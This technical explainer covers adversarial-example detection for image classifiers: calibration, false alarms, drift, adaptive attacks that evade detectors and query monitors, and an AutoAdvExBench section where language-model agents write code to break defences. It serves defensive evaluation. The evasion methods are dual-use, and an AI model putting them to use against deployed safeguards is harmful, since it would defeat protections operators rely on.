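On CIFAR-10, a guarantee with a radius of 0.5 covers FGSM at two grey levels but not at three. On the larger pictures, the weakest FGSM perturbation that an 8-bit file can store is about 15 times the radius of 0.1. Within that radius, an attacker could change at most 650 of the 150,528 values by a single grey level. The detector may still flag a full FGSM perturbation, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

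## Setting the alarm threshold and handling rejected images

The threshold on a detector's suspicion score determines how many attacks it catches and how many honest users it stops.

### Choosing a threshold from legitimate pictures

An operator can set the threshold without any adversarial examples, by scoring legitimate pictures that played no part in building the detector and choosing a value that few of them exceed. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give an exact rule. For n calibration pictures and a target false positive rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the score in position k as the threshold:

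k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 1,000 pictures and a target of 1%, k is 991, so nine of the calibration pictures score above the threshold.

The rule keeps the false positive rate at or below the target on average, if future legitimate images resemble the calibration images. A single calibration set, especially a small one, may still give a higher rate. Yun and colleagues drew 100 calibration sets of each size from CIFAR-10, with a target of 5%.

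| Calibration pictures | Average false positive rate | Rate that one threshold in 20 exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 8.32% |
| 500 | 5.50% | 7.12% |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 6.20% |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 5.76% |

Lower false alarm targets require many more clean pictures. A target of one false alarm in 10,000 requires at least 9,999, because the rule gives no usable threshold with fewer. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) sets the threshold so that every clean test picture passes. Even if 10,000 clean pictures all pass, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000.

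A certified detector's threshold comes from the attack budget instead, so its false positive rate can be far higher. When Zhang and colleagues tested an L∞ version of their detector on CIFAR-10 with a budget of only 1.5/255, it caught 99.5% of attacks but flagged 80% of clean images.

### What a high AUC can hide

Papers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. An AUC of 100% means the detector separates attacked images from clean ones perfectly, and 50% is no better than guessing.

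The AUC covers false positive rates from 0 to 100%, but most operators can tolerate only the lowest. If a service can accept a rate of at most 0.01%, a detector with an AUC of 99.99% can still catch no adversarial images at that rate.

Yun and colleagues found a milder version of the problem on CIFAR-10. Against FGSM at ε = 8/255, their detector caught 95.4% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 10%, 86.8% at 5% and 57.7% at 1%. Their published points on the curve imply an AUC of about 97%, yet the detector missed 42% of the attacks at the strictest threshold. Deepfake detectors have the same problem. In *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), one had a nearly perfect AUC under two training conditions, but its detection rate at low false positive rates differed substantially between them.

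### A million pictures a day

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 images a day and 100 of them are adversarial. We assume this share because operators rarely know the real one. The table shows results for this traffic at two feature squeezing thresholds, calculated from the rates that Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with static attacks.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
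| Detection rate | 84.53% | 61.88% |
| False positive rate | 4.93% | 1.28% |
| Attacks caught | 85 | 62 |
| Attacks missed | 15 | 38 |
| False alarms | about 49,300 | about 12,800 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.17% | 0.48% |

With the looser threshold, only about one alarm in 580 is a real attack, although the detector's AUC is 95.74%. If a reviewer needs ten seconds per alarm, checking a day's alarms takes about 137 hours. The stricter threshold cuts this to 36 hours but misses more than twice as many attacks.

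The detection rates in the table cover eleven kinds of attack. The detector caught only 20.8% of FGSM images, so if all 100 adversarial images came from FGSM, the looser threshold would produce about 21 true alarms and the same 49,300 false ones.

False alarms outnumber real ones because legitimate pictures outnumber adversarial ones by 9,999 to 1, while at the looser threshold an adversarial picture is only about 17 times as likely to trigger an alarm as a legitimate one. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 12,000. The proportion of real alarms depends just as much on the assumed share of adversarial pictures. If that share were 1%, about 15% of the alarms at the looser threshold would be real.

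Whether any threshold is worth using depends on how much harm a successful attack does compared with a lost correct answer. In Yun and colleagues' tests, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate reduced the share of clean pictures that received a correct label from 92.49% to 91.77%. It raised the share of FGSM pictures that the service either flagged or labelled correctly from 25.75% to 71.43%. If 100 in a million pictures were attacks, the service would lose about 7,200 correct answers to stop about 46 attacks. At that rate, the detector is worth using only if a successful attack does roughly 160 times as much harm as a lost correct answer, which could easily be true for a door lock but probably not for a photo album.

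### Why false alarms increase after launch

A threshold keeps its false positive rate only while legitimate images stay similar to the calibration set. Yun and colleagues altered clean CIFAR-10 images in five ordinary ways and measured how the false positive rate changed at a threshold set to give 5%.

| Change to the pictures | False positives, original threshold | False positives, new threshold |
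|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

If 2% of the uploads in the million-picture service were pixelated to this degree, perhaps because an app update shrank them, they alone would cause about 15,800 false alarms a day. A new camera with a noisier sensor could have a similar effect. Setting a new threshold on similar pictures brought the false alarm rate back to about 5% in every case. But a higher threshold usually lets more attacks through, so the operator has to measure the detection rate again.

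Some detectors are more sensitive to noise than others. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) still separated clean from adversarial CIFAR-10 images with 96.43% accuracy when the images contained random noise.

Compression can disrupt a detector as much as pixelation can. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes a detector that measures how the outputs of several deepfake classifiers change when an image is cropped. In a pilot, it had an AUC of 98.1% and flagged fewer than 0.5% of unattacked deepfakes. On test images from a competition, its false positive rate depended on the images' estimated JPEG quality.

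| Estimated JPEG quality | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 87.2% |
| 60 to 69 | 43.1% |
| 80 to 89 | 10.5% |
| 90 or above | 6.7% |

Compression changed the classifiers' answers in much the same way as an attack. The same could happen on a service whose users forward pictures through messaging apps, which often recompress them.

Changes in light and weather also affect outdoor cameras. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists both as causes of unfamiliar inputs in driving. Yun and colleagues' brightness and contrast results suggest that a dull day need not cause many false alarms, but they don't cover fog or rain on the lens.

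An alarm on an unusual image that nobody has attacked can be correct. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that some changes make the classification task meaningless, and then the service should discard the answer whether or not anyone attacked the image. Mild changes are different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many users would rather have a model handle noisy images, or images from a different hospital, than merely flag them, which is sensible when the change is mild.

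#### Uneven false alarms

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups of pictures. A rate of 5% overall could mean 3.3% for nine-tenths of users and 20% for the rest. The measured examples come from deepfake detection, where a detector in *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (2021) was 90.1% accurate overall but had error rates between 7.6% and 13% across gender and racial groups. *FairReL* (2026) focuses on differences in false positives because wrongly flagging a real face can directly harm an innocent user.

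In *FairTalking-Bench*, detectors trained on demographically balanced sets generally treated groups more equally and also detected more fakes. The operator of an image classifier can at least measure false positives separately for each label, camera and user group. The operator can also set separate thresholds, but each needs its own calibration images, which may be scarce for rare labels.

### What to do with a flagged picture

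The table compares five responses to an alarm.

| Response | Delay | Main cost | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the picture | Almost none | Honest users lose the service | The picture triggered an alarm |
| Ask for another picture | Seconds to minutes | Honest users' time | The same, with another chance to try |
| Send it to a person | Minutes to days | Wages | Little, unless only flagged pictures are slow |
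| Use a second model | Milliseconds to seconds | Computing | Little, if the reply looks normal |
| Take a safe action | Almost none | A stopped vehicle or a grounded drone | Whatever is visible from outside |

The best response to a rejected image depends on the service. Zhang and colleagues suggest human review for content moderation, additional proof of identity for face recognition and a safe stop for vehicles. In their design, a rejected image gets no label. An attacker can still use a series of rejections to learn which changes avoid the alarm, so a plain rejection reveals more than a review that looks the same to every user.

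Asking for another picture works well if a passing shadow or a shaky hand caused the alarm. If the cause is the user's camera or the app's compression, the next picture will probably trigger an alarm too. Asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, avoids this problem and also keeps out an attacker who has only an altered picture.

A second model can reduce the number of pictures that people have to check. If a second detector had the same rates as feature squeezing at the looser threshold and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the 49,300 false alarms to about 2,400 and keep 71 of the 85 real attacks. Almost 3% of the remaining alarms would then be real. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a badly compressed picture may trigger both detectors. If the second model is another classifier that supplies the final label, the attack may also transfer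 to it.

### Delay and computing cost

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the time available is tens of milliseconds for a vehicle's vision system and hundreds for moderation or face recognition. On a V100, an older data-centre chip, the two basic versions of their detector took 190 and 421 milliseconds per ImageNet picture. Both are too slow for a vehicle but may be fast enough for moderation or face recognition. Checking a million pictures a day would take more than two V100s running around the clock with the faster version, and almost five with the slower one.

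Other detectors vary widely in the computing resources they need. *Provable Adversarial Detection* lists runtimes from 0.005 to 0.152 seconds for six detectors on CIFAR-10, and one of them needed 11.8 GB of graphics memory. Yun and colleagues' detector adds 2.59 million parameters to a classifier that has 1.73 million. Another detector, BEYOND, relies on a separate pretrained network and adds 20.62 million.

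Running a slow defence only on flagged pictures saves most of its computing time. Cleaning a million pictures with the diffusion purifier NADD would take one H100 chip 12.5 days, while cleaning only those that feature squeezing flags at the looser threshold would take about 15 hours. However, any attacks that feature squeezing misses would not be purified.

### Deliberate false alarms

Someone who wants to disrupt a service can try to trigger alarms on purpose, without using gradients or even making the classifier give a wrong label. If reviewers can check 1,000 images a day and the detector flags 79% of pixelated ones, about 1,300 pixelated uploads would use up that day's capacity. Where an alarm makes a vehicle stop, a printed pattern beside the road might be enough to stop it.

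The operator has to decide in advance what happens when the review queue is full. Releasing unchecked images would let an attacker hide a real attack behind a flood of false alarms, while holding them all would block honest users. Limiting how many places in the queue one account can take and monitoring each user's uploads over time both make flooding harder. Reserving some review time for established customers keeps part of the service running.

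### What to log and when to recalibrate

Useful records for each picture include:

- the suspicion score, even if the picture passed, with the threshold and the versions of the detector, classifier and preparation code
- the predicted label, camera or app, file format, dimensions and estimated JPEG quality
- the response to any alarm, the delay it added and the reviewer's verdict.

Reviewers also need to see a random sample of unflagged pictures, since alarms alone give no information about missed attacks.

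When attacks are rare, the share of all pictures that trigger an alarm is a good estimate of the false positive rate. In the million-picture service, 100 attacks change that share by at most 0.01 percentage points, so it would not reveal them. If the share rises from 5% to 7%, the legitimate pictures or the software have almost certainly changed.

If a camera sends 10,000 legitimate pictures a day and the false positive rate is 5%, the daily count of alarms will rarely fall outside 435 to 565 by chance. A count outside that range is a sign of drift, as is a change in the typical score or a cluster of alarms from one camera, file format or label.

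Running a fixed set of clean and adversarial images through the service every day helps to find the cause of a rise in alarms. If the scores for this set change, something in the software has changed. If the scores stay the same while alarms on live images increase, the incoming images have changed.

The adversarial pictures in this set matter because a drifting detector can also stop raising alarms. Kim and colleagues built a second detector that measured how far a picture's activations were from normal ones, and it separated the pilot pictures perfectly, with an AUC of 100%. When they recomputed the normal activations from the full set of pictures, the average distance became 6.75 times larger. Under the old decision rule, the detector then missed all 1,002 of the adversarial pictures they had made themselves. An operator watching only the number of alarms could have mistaken this for an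 improvement.

Yun and colleagues advise collecting new legitimate pictures and recalibrating after any change to the classifier, the preparation steps or the kind of pictures that arrive. The new pictures need to come from a source the operator trusts. If the operator recalibrates on recent uploads, an attacker can first send many high-scoring pictures to raise the threshold and then get a real attack through.

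## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it

Most of the detection rates and cleaning results so far came from static attacks. Someone who knows that a service smooths or screens its uploads can look for a picture that gets past the whole system. Many defences that did well against static attacks have failed against adaptive attacks like this.

### One picture that meets both conditions

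A static attacker needs a picture that is within the budget and that the classifier mislabels. If there is a detector, an adaptive attacker also needs the picture's suspicion score to stay below the threshold. If there is a filter, the classifier has to mislabel the filtered picture. In both cases, the adaptive attacker treats the classifier and the defence as one program and looks for an input on which the whole program fails.

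The four-pixel classifier from the earlier FGSM example can show the difference. Suppose its operator adds a detector that flags any picture with a roughness above 0.40, where roughness is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.15.

| Picture | Pixel values | Classifier's score | Label | Roughness | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
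| Original | 0.60, 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.8 | Class 1 (correct) | 0.30 | No |
| FGSM | 0.45, 0.55, 0.35, 0.65 | −0.4 | Class 0 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Adaptive | 0.45, 0.45, 0.35, 0.55 | −0.1 | Class 0 | 0.30 | No |

The adaptive picture gets the wrong label and is exactly as rough as the original. The detector still made the attack harder, because the classifier's score is only 0.1 past the boundary, down from 0.4. An attacker usually has far more freedom with a real photograph, because a single suspicion score restricts only one combination of the photograph's 150,528 values.

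Researchers report the result of an adaptive attack as either the success rate within a fixed budget or the average change the attacker needed to succeed. If a defence works, the success rate falls a lot or the necessary change becomes large enough for people to notice.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner ran adaptive attacks on the same ten detectors they had tested with static attacks. They assumed an attacker who knows the parameters of both the classifier and the detector. None withstood the attack. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

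The table gives the average L2 change that the attack needed with and without some of these defences.

| Defence | Pictures | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" label | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the picture | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Second network that examines hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density in the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
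| Disagreement when random units are off | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Disagreement when random units are off | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The retrained classifier caught 98.5% of static attacks on MNIST. The adaptive attack succeeded every time and needed a change only 10% larger. If the change were spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, it would rise from about 19 grey levels per pixel to 21.

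On MNIST, the density detector and the detector that switches off random units required the largest changes, large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the density detector had already failed against static attacks. Switching off random units increased the necessary change about fivefold, to 1.1, but that is only about five grey levels per value, which Carlini and Wagner judged imperceptible. They considered switching off random units the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

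One of the ten defences was a blur that replaced each pixel with the average of its 3×3 neighbourhood. It undid 80% of static attacks that had only just succeeded. An adaptive attack needed no larger change to the image than it did without the blur, because the averaging is equivalent to an extra convolutional layer and the attacker can compute the gradient through it.

Another defence reduced each image of a digit to a few principal components before classifying it. With 25 components, the attacker had to change the image nearly three times as much as with all 784. However, both results came from versions of a small, fully connected network. An ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate and harder to attack, so the improvement came from a weak baseline.

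Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. To test the retrained classifier, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data and the defender the other half. The attacker built a copy of the defended system and attacked that. The resulting pictures fooled the real system 98% of the time, with an average change of 5.3. The same procedure against an undefended classifier also succeeded 98% of the time, with a change of 5.1. The detector therefore increased the change the attacker needed by only 0.2, much less than lacking the classifier's weights did.

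An adaptive test can also be too weak, which makes a poor defence look fairly good. In Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the detector that switches off random units, it still caught 60% of the adversarial pictures. They found that their search was working badly. After they reformulated the attacker's goal, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

### The dispute over feature squeezing

Feature squeezing compares a classifier's predictions before and after filtering, and relies on different filters undoing different attacks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested it with adaptive attacks on samples of 100 pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out any the classifier already got wrong. The attacks succeeded on every remaining picture, against each filter alone and against the combined detector. The table shows the average L2 change they needed.

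| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding alone (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2×2 median filter alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Detector that combines both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.601 is about three grey levels per value. The detector gave the altered pictures an average suspicion score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 it gave the originals.

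On CIFAR-10, the combined detector seems easier to beat than rounding alone. This is odd, because a picture that evades the combined detector gets similar predictions before and after rounding, so it will usually defeat rounding alone too. The attack on rounding therefore probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. The average change an attack finds is only an upper limit on the change an attacker needs, and a better attack may lower it.

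Xu and colleagues, who introduced feature squeezing, replied by running the same attack on their own MNIST classifier and detector. Their threshold was 0.0029, about a hundred times stricter than the 0.3076 that He and colleagues had used. The untargeted attack now succeeded on 68% of the digits, and targeted attacks succeeded on 44% or 24%, depending on the target label.

They also objected that the attack did not limit how much any pixel could change. In the successful untargeted examples, the most altered pixel changed by 0.79 on average, most of the way from black to white, and some of the digits were hard to recognise. When they capped the change at 0.3 per pixel, a common limit for MNIST, the untargeted attack succeeded on 1% of the digits and the targeted attacks on none.

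Next, they made the detector unpredictable by choosing the cut-off between black and white at random instead of fixing it at 0.5. Without the cap, this reduced the untargeted attack's success from 68% to 17%. When the attacker accounted for several possible cut-offs, success rose to 46.5%, though the changes became even larger and more conspicuous.

He and colleagues' 100% success rate shows that there are images that beat the detector, while the 1% in the reply shows that on digits this attack seldom finds one within a cap of 0.3. The 1% may still be too low, because an attack designed for a per-pixel limit might have succeeded more often. This one was designed to keep the L2 change small, and the inventors imposed the cap by clipping its perturbations.

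The reply also covers only digits, because the inventors had no version of one of their colour filters that worked with the attack. The CIFAR-10 result from He and colleagues therefore stands, though for a detector with two filters instead of three. Their attack needed only small changes to the images, so complaints about unrecognisable pictures don't apply to it. The evidence indicates that feature squeezing does not stop an informed attacker from fooling a service that classifies colour photographs.

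#### Combining several detectors

Warren He and colleagues tested whether detectors with different weaknesses could together catch what each one misses. They combined three of the ten detectors and rejected a picture if any of them flagged it. The average change an attacker needed to make on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still less than one grey level per value.

Adversarial pictures that evade one detector often evade others, much as they transfer between classifiers. Pictures made to evade the network that examines hidden layers also evaded the density detector 92% of the time, while those made to evade the density detector evaded the network 18% of the time. Using several detectors can still help against static attacks, but the number of detectors is poor evidence of protection against adaptive ones.

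### Why rounding and randomness often only hide the gradient

Rounding pixel values has no useful gradient, so it stops a simple gradient attack, but it doesn't make the classifier less sensitive to changes large enough to survive the rounding. He and colleagues computed gradients on a copy of the network without the rounding step, then tested each altered picture on the real system. The attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture they tried.

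The same approach works for many other transformations. A filter has to leave most of a picture intact, or the classifier will make mistakes on ordinary uploads. If the output closely resembles the input, an attacker can often use the gradient computed without the filter. A filter that changed pictures enough to make this gradient useless would usually reduce accuracy on clean pictures too.

Randomness is limited in a similar way, because a clean photograph must still get the same label almost every time a service randomly shifts, blurs or rounds it. An attacker can therefore look for a perturbation that works across most of the random versions. This perturbation usually has to be larger than one that works against a single fixed version, so randomness can add some protection. For example, switching off random units increased the required size fivefold on CIFAR-10.

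An attacker who can upload the same picture repeatedly also gets several chances to beat a randomised defence. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 84% of the time. A test that scores each picture only once would therefore underestimate this attacker's chance of success.

Researchers have known about masked gradients for years, but *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) still names them as the most common cause of incorrect robustness claims.

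#### Diffusion purifiers

Diffusion purifiers are especially hard to test because a thorough adaptive attack has to follow the gradient through every stage of noise removal and average it over many random runs. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and averages 20 runs at each. At 4.13 seconds per run, the time given earlier for DiffPure, one picture would take about 2.3 hours, not counting the extra time for gradients. A test on 512 pictures would occupy one chip for about seven weeks. Testers are therefore strongly tempted to use fewer runs or an approximate gradient, and either can make the purifier look stronger than it is.

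In the ImageNet comparison described earlier, no purifier beat the best adversarially trained network by more than about 5 percentage points. The robust accuracies of 65% to 75% for other purifiers come from different tests, and such high figures need evidence that the attack fully accounted for the purifier. Purification may be a useful defence, but the evidence that it is much better than adversarial training is weak.

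### What a strong detector would imply

The difference in difficulty between rejecting a suspicious picture and working out its correct label is smaller than it looks. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that any detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, although the classifier would be far too slow to use.

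The proof treats the detector and the original classifier as one system that either labels a picture or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean picture x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x and labels it correctly.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every picture within distance ε of x.

The new classifier receives a picture x′, which an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2, and runs the system on it. If the system accepts x′, the classifier returns the system's label. Otherwise, it searches the pictures within ε/2 of x′ until it finds one that the system accepts, and returns the system's label for that picture.

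This classifier gives the right answer whenever the original system is robust on x at distance ε:

1. Suppose the system accepts x′. Since x′ is within ε of x, the second condition guarantees that its label is correct.
2. Suppose the system rejects x′. The search must find an acceptable picture, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the system accepts x.
3. The search may stop at some other accepted picture, z. The distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to x′ plus the distance from x′ to z, which is ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The system accepted z, so the second condition guarantees that its label is also correct.

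The new classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is therefore at least as high as the original system's at ε. The argument works for L∞, L2 or any other distance metric. It resembles the standard result that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

The search makes the classifier impractical. For a CIFAR-10 picture with ε = 8/255, it covers changes of up to four grey levels in either direction. Each of the picture's 3,072 values therefore has nine possibilities, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ pictures to search.

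#### Checking published claims

The theorem gives a way to check whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. The system's robust accuracy is at least

1 − false positive rate − share of attacks missed − classifier's ordinary error rate

For example, one CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 had a false positive rate of 20% and missed 19% of attacks of L2 size up to 4.0. Its classifier misclassified 5% of clean images. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%, and therefore that a slow classifier exists with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.0. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at that distance.

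Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The results claimed for twelve of them implied a classifier more robust than the best then known, in most cases by a wide margin. One of the twelve was feature squeezing, whose ImageNet results implied a robust accuracy of 67% at an L2 distance of 0.5, against 54% for the best classifier in the comparison. The attack size in one MNIST claim was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker allowed changes that large could often replace the picture with a genuine example of another digit, which no detector could reasonably flag.

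The theorem does not prove these claims false, because a classifier this robust might be possible if it runs slowly. But nobody knows how to use extra computing time to make classifiers so much more robust, and the construction uses no training data beyond what the detector had. More likely, the tests were too weak. Most of the 14 used only static attacks, so their results do not cover every picture within ε, which the theorem requires.

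The results for certified defences, which come from proofs instead of attacks, fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% against changes of up to 8/255. A detector may therefore be able to handle changes about twice as large as a classifier can, but a claim that it handles much larger ones needs unusually strong evidence.

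### Adaptive tests of the 2026 detectors

Newer papers are more likely to include an adaptive attack from the start. The table covers two of the detectors described earlier: the hardened copy that checks the classifier's labels and the margin detector with partial certification. For the margin detector, it shows the slower version, which also uses a nearby high-margin point.

| Detector | Pictures | Attack limit | Successful attacks missed | False positives |
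|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 5.6% |
| Verifier | CIFAR-10 | L2, 3.0 | 95.6% | 5.6% |
| Verifier | STL-10 | L2, 3.0 | 37.6% | 5.3% |
| Margin detector | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.1 | 0% | 29.9% |
| Margin detector | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 0% | 93.6% |
| Margin detector | ImageNet | L2, 0.1 | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| Margin detector | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 0.4% | 53.5% |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the verifier on adaptive attacks with an L∞ limit, but it still missed more than half of such attacks on CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected only 21.5% of them. These results are believable because, by Tramèr's formula, they imply a robust accuracy of about 30% at 4/255, well below the 79% that the best classifiers in his comparison had already reached.

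The verifier did much worse against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 partly because they were allowed larger changes. Changing every value by eight grey levels has an L2 size of 1.74 on these small pictures, so an L2 limit of 3.0 allows everything the L∞ attacker could do and more. On 96 by 96 pixel STL-10 pictures, the same change has an L2 size of 5.2. The L2 limit is therefore tighter there for an attack that changes every value, which may explain why the verifier missed fewer attacks.

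The margin detector missed almost no attacks, but only within very small budgets and often with many false alarms. Because the detector flags small margins, Zhang and colleagues designed their adaptive attack to produce the most confident wrong answer. The attack was not designed to manipulate the detector's estimate of how quickly the network's outputs can change, so a better-informed attacker might do more damage.

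Their main measure for these tests is the attack's success rate against the classifier multiplied by the share of attacks that the detector misses. On ImageNet, this never exceeded 2.8%, even for the faster version of the detector. At a radius of 0.1, however, the attack fooled the classifier on only 14.1% of pictures. The faster version's detection rate fell from 99.5% under a static attack to 87.4% under the adaptive one, but the combined figure of 1.8% does not show this drop.

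The adaptive attack also weakened the certification. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.1, the slower version had flagged and certified 75.0% of static attacks. It also flagged every adaptive attack, but certified only 8.5% of them. A more cautious estimate raised this to 77.5%, but it added 2 percentage points to the false positive rate and more than doubled the computing time.

GraphRectify, the detector designed to keep working when the classifier changes, had an average AUC of 87.7% under attacks aimed at both the detector and the classifier. That average may be too optimistic, because some of the attacks seem to have been weaker than they could have been. More steps should make evasion easier, but the AUC was 83.6% under FGSM, which takes one step, and 91.2% under an attack with 100 steps. The longer attack may have used its extra steps to increase the classifier's error rather than to evade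 the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far list stronger adaptive attacks as future work.

### Language-model agents as testers

Adaptive testing used to require an expert to study each defence and write a new attack. AutoAdvExBench measures how well language models can do this work as agents that write, run and revise code. The benchmark, published in March 2025, contains 51 working implementations of defences from 46 research papers and 24 simplified versions from a course for people learning to test defences. An agent breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half its clean value within a standard perturbation budget, such as 8/255 for colour pictures.

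| Model | Research defences broken | Course defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |

Carlini and colleagues divided the agent's task into four stages: running the defended classifier, obtaining usable gradients, making FGSM work and extending it to an iterative attack. FGSM served as a quick test of whether the gradients pointed in a useful direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 research defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11.

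One model failed 40 times, and 29 of those failures came before it had tried any attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. The low success rates therefore mostly reflect the models' trouble with research code and are not evidence that the unbroken defences are robust. A successful attack also doesn't prove that a defence is worthless, because some implementations may have used poor settings.

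Even then, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Coding agents have improved greatly since March 2025, so 13% and 21% are now best read as minimums. An operator can't assume an attacker lacks the skill to adapt, and a vendor has little excuse for skipping an adaptive test.

### A checklist for judging a claimed defence

Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they studied before testing them, because those seven had no public code. Their advice included releasing code, using strong attacks and testing on more than MNIST. The table adds points from the later cases.

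| What to check | Good evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the attack | The attack covers the classifier, the preparation steps and the defence together | The attack covers only the classifier |
| Strength of the attack | Testers tried several strong attacks and investigated the ones that failed | Testers used only FGSM, or stopped after one adaptive attack failed |
| Size of the change | Success rates at several budgets, with the measure and pixel scale | No limit on the change, or only one very small budget |
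| Kind of change | Separate results for L∞ and L2 attacks | Results only for the kind of attack used in training |
| Rounding and other steps with no useful slope | The attack works around them, and query and transfer attacks do no better | The gradients are mostly zero |
| Randomness | The attack allows for it, and the test includes repeated uploads | The attacker prepares for only one random version |
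| False alarms | Detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% or lower | Only an AUC or an overall accuracy |
| Test pictures | Pictures like those the service receives | Only handwritten digits |
| Comparison | A good ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, at the same budget | A weak network that any change would improve |
| Plausibility | Tramèr's formula gives a believable classifier at half the distance | The implied classifier far exceeds the best known, with no explanation |
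| Independent testing | Outsiders have the code and weights and have tried to break the defence | Only the inventors have tested it |

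## Choosing controls for a particular deployment

Filters and detectors that examine one image at a time often fail against an attacker who has prepared for them. An operator can add controls that monitor users over time, harden the classifier itself or limit what an attacker can reach. Which controls are worth adding depends on who is likely to attack and how.

### Watching for runs of similar pictures

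An attacker who works from a service's answers has to send it many slightly different versions of one picture. Query monitoring looks for such runs. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed an early version with four steps:

1. A small network converts each upload into 256 numbers. Training makes these numbers similar for pictures that look alike, even if one is slightly rotated or brighter.
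2. The monitor finds the 50 earlier uploads from the same user that are closest to the new one.
3. It averages the 50 distances.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it raises an alarm and the operator can close the account.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures would raise an alarm if a user sent them in random order. One attack that estimates gradients needed an average of 325,200 queries to make an adversarial example and triggered 6,377 alarms. The boundary attack needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both triggered about one alarm per 51 queries, which is close to the maximum because the monitor needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison and clears the user's history after each alarm.

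An attacker with enough accounts can continue after losing a few hundred, so Blacklight (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each upload with recent uploads from every account. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, splits the picture into short runs of pixels and hashes each run. A small perturbation leaves many of the rounded runs unchanged, so two versions of a picture share many hashes. Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries, and rejecting every matching upload reduced the attacks' success rate to 0%.

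Those rejections also help the attacker. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues first sent test pictures to learn how different two uploads had to be to avoid a match. They then ran ordinary query attacks with changes of about that size and replaced any picture the service rejected. Success rates against four monitors, including Blacklight and the 2019 design, rose to almost 100% on several datasets. The attacks still succeeded at a high rate after Feng and colleagues modified the monitors.

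A monitor with a stricter threshold catches more query-based attacks but also stops more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on the detection rate that a broad class of these monitors can reach at a given false positive rate.

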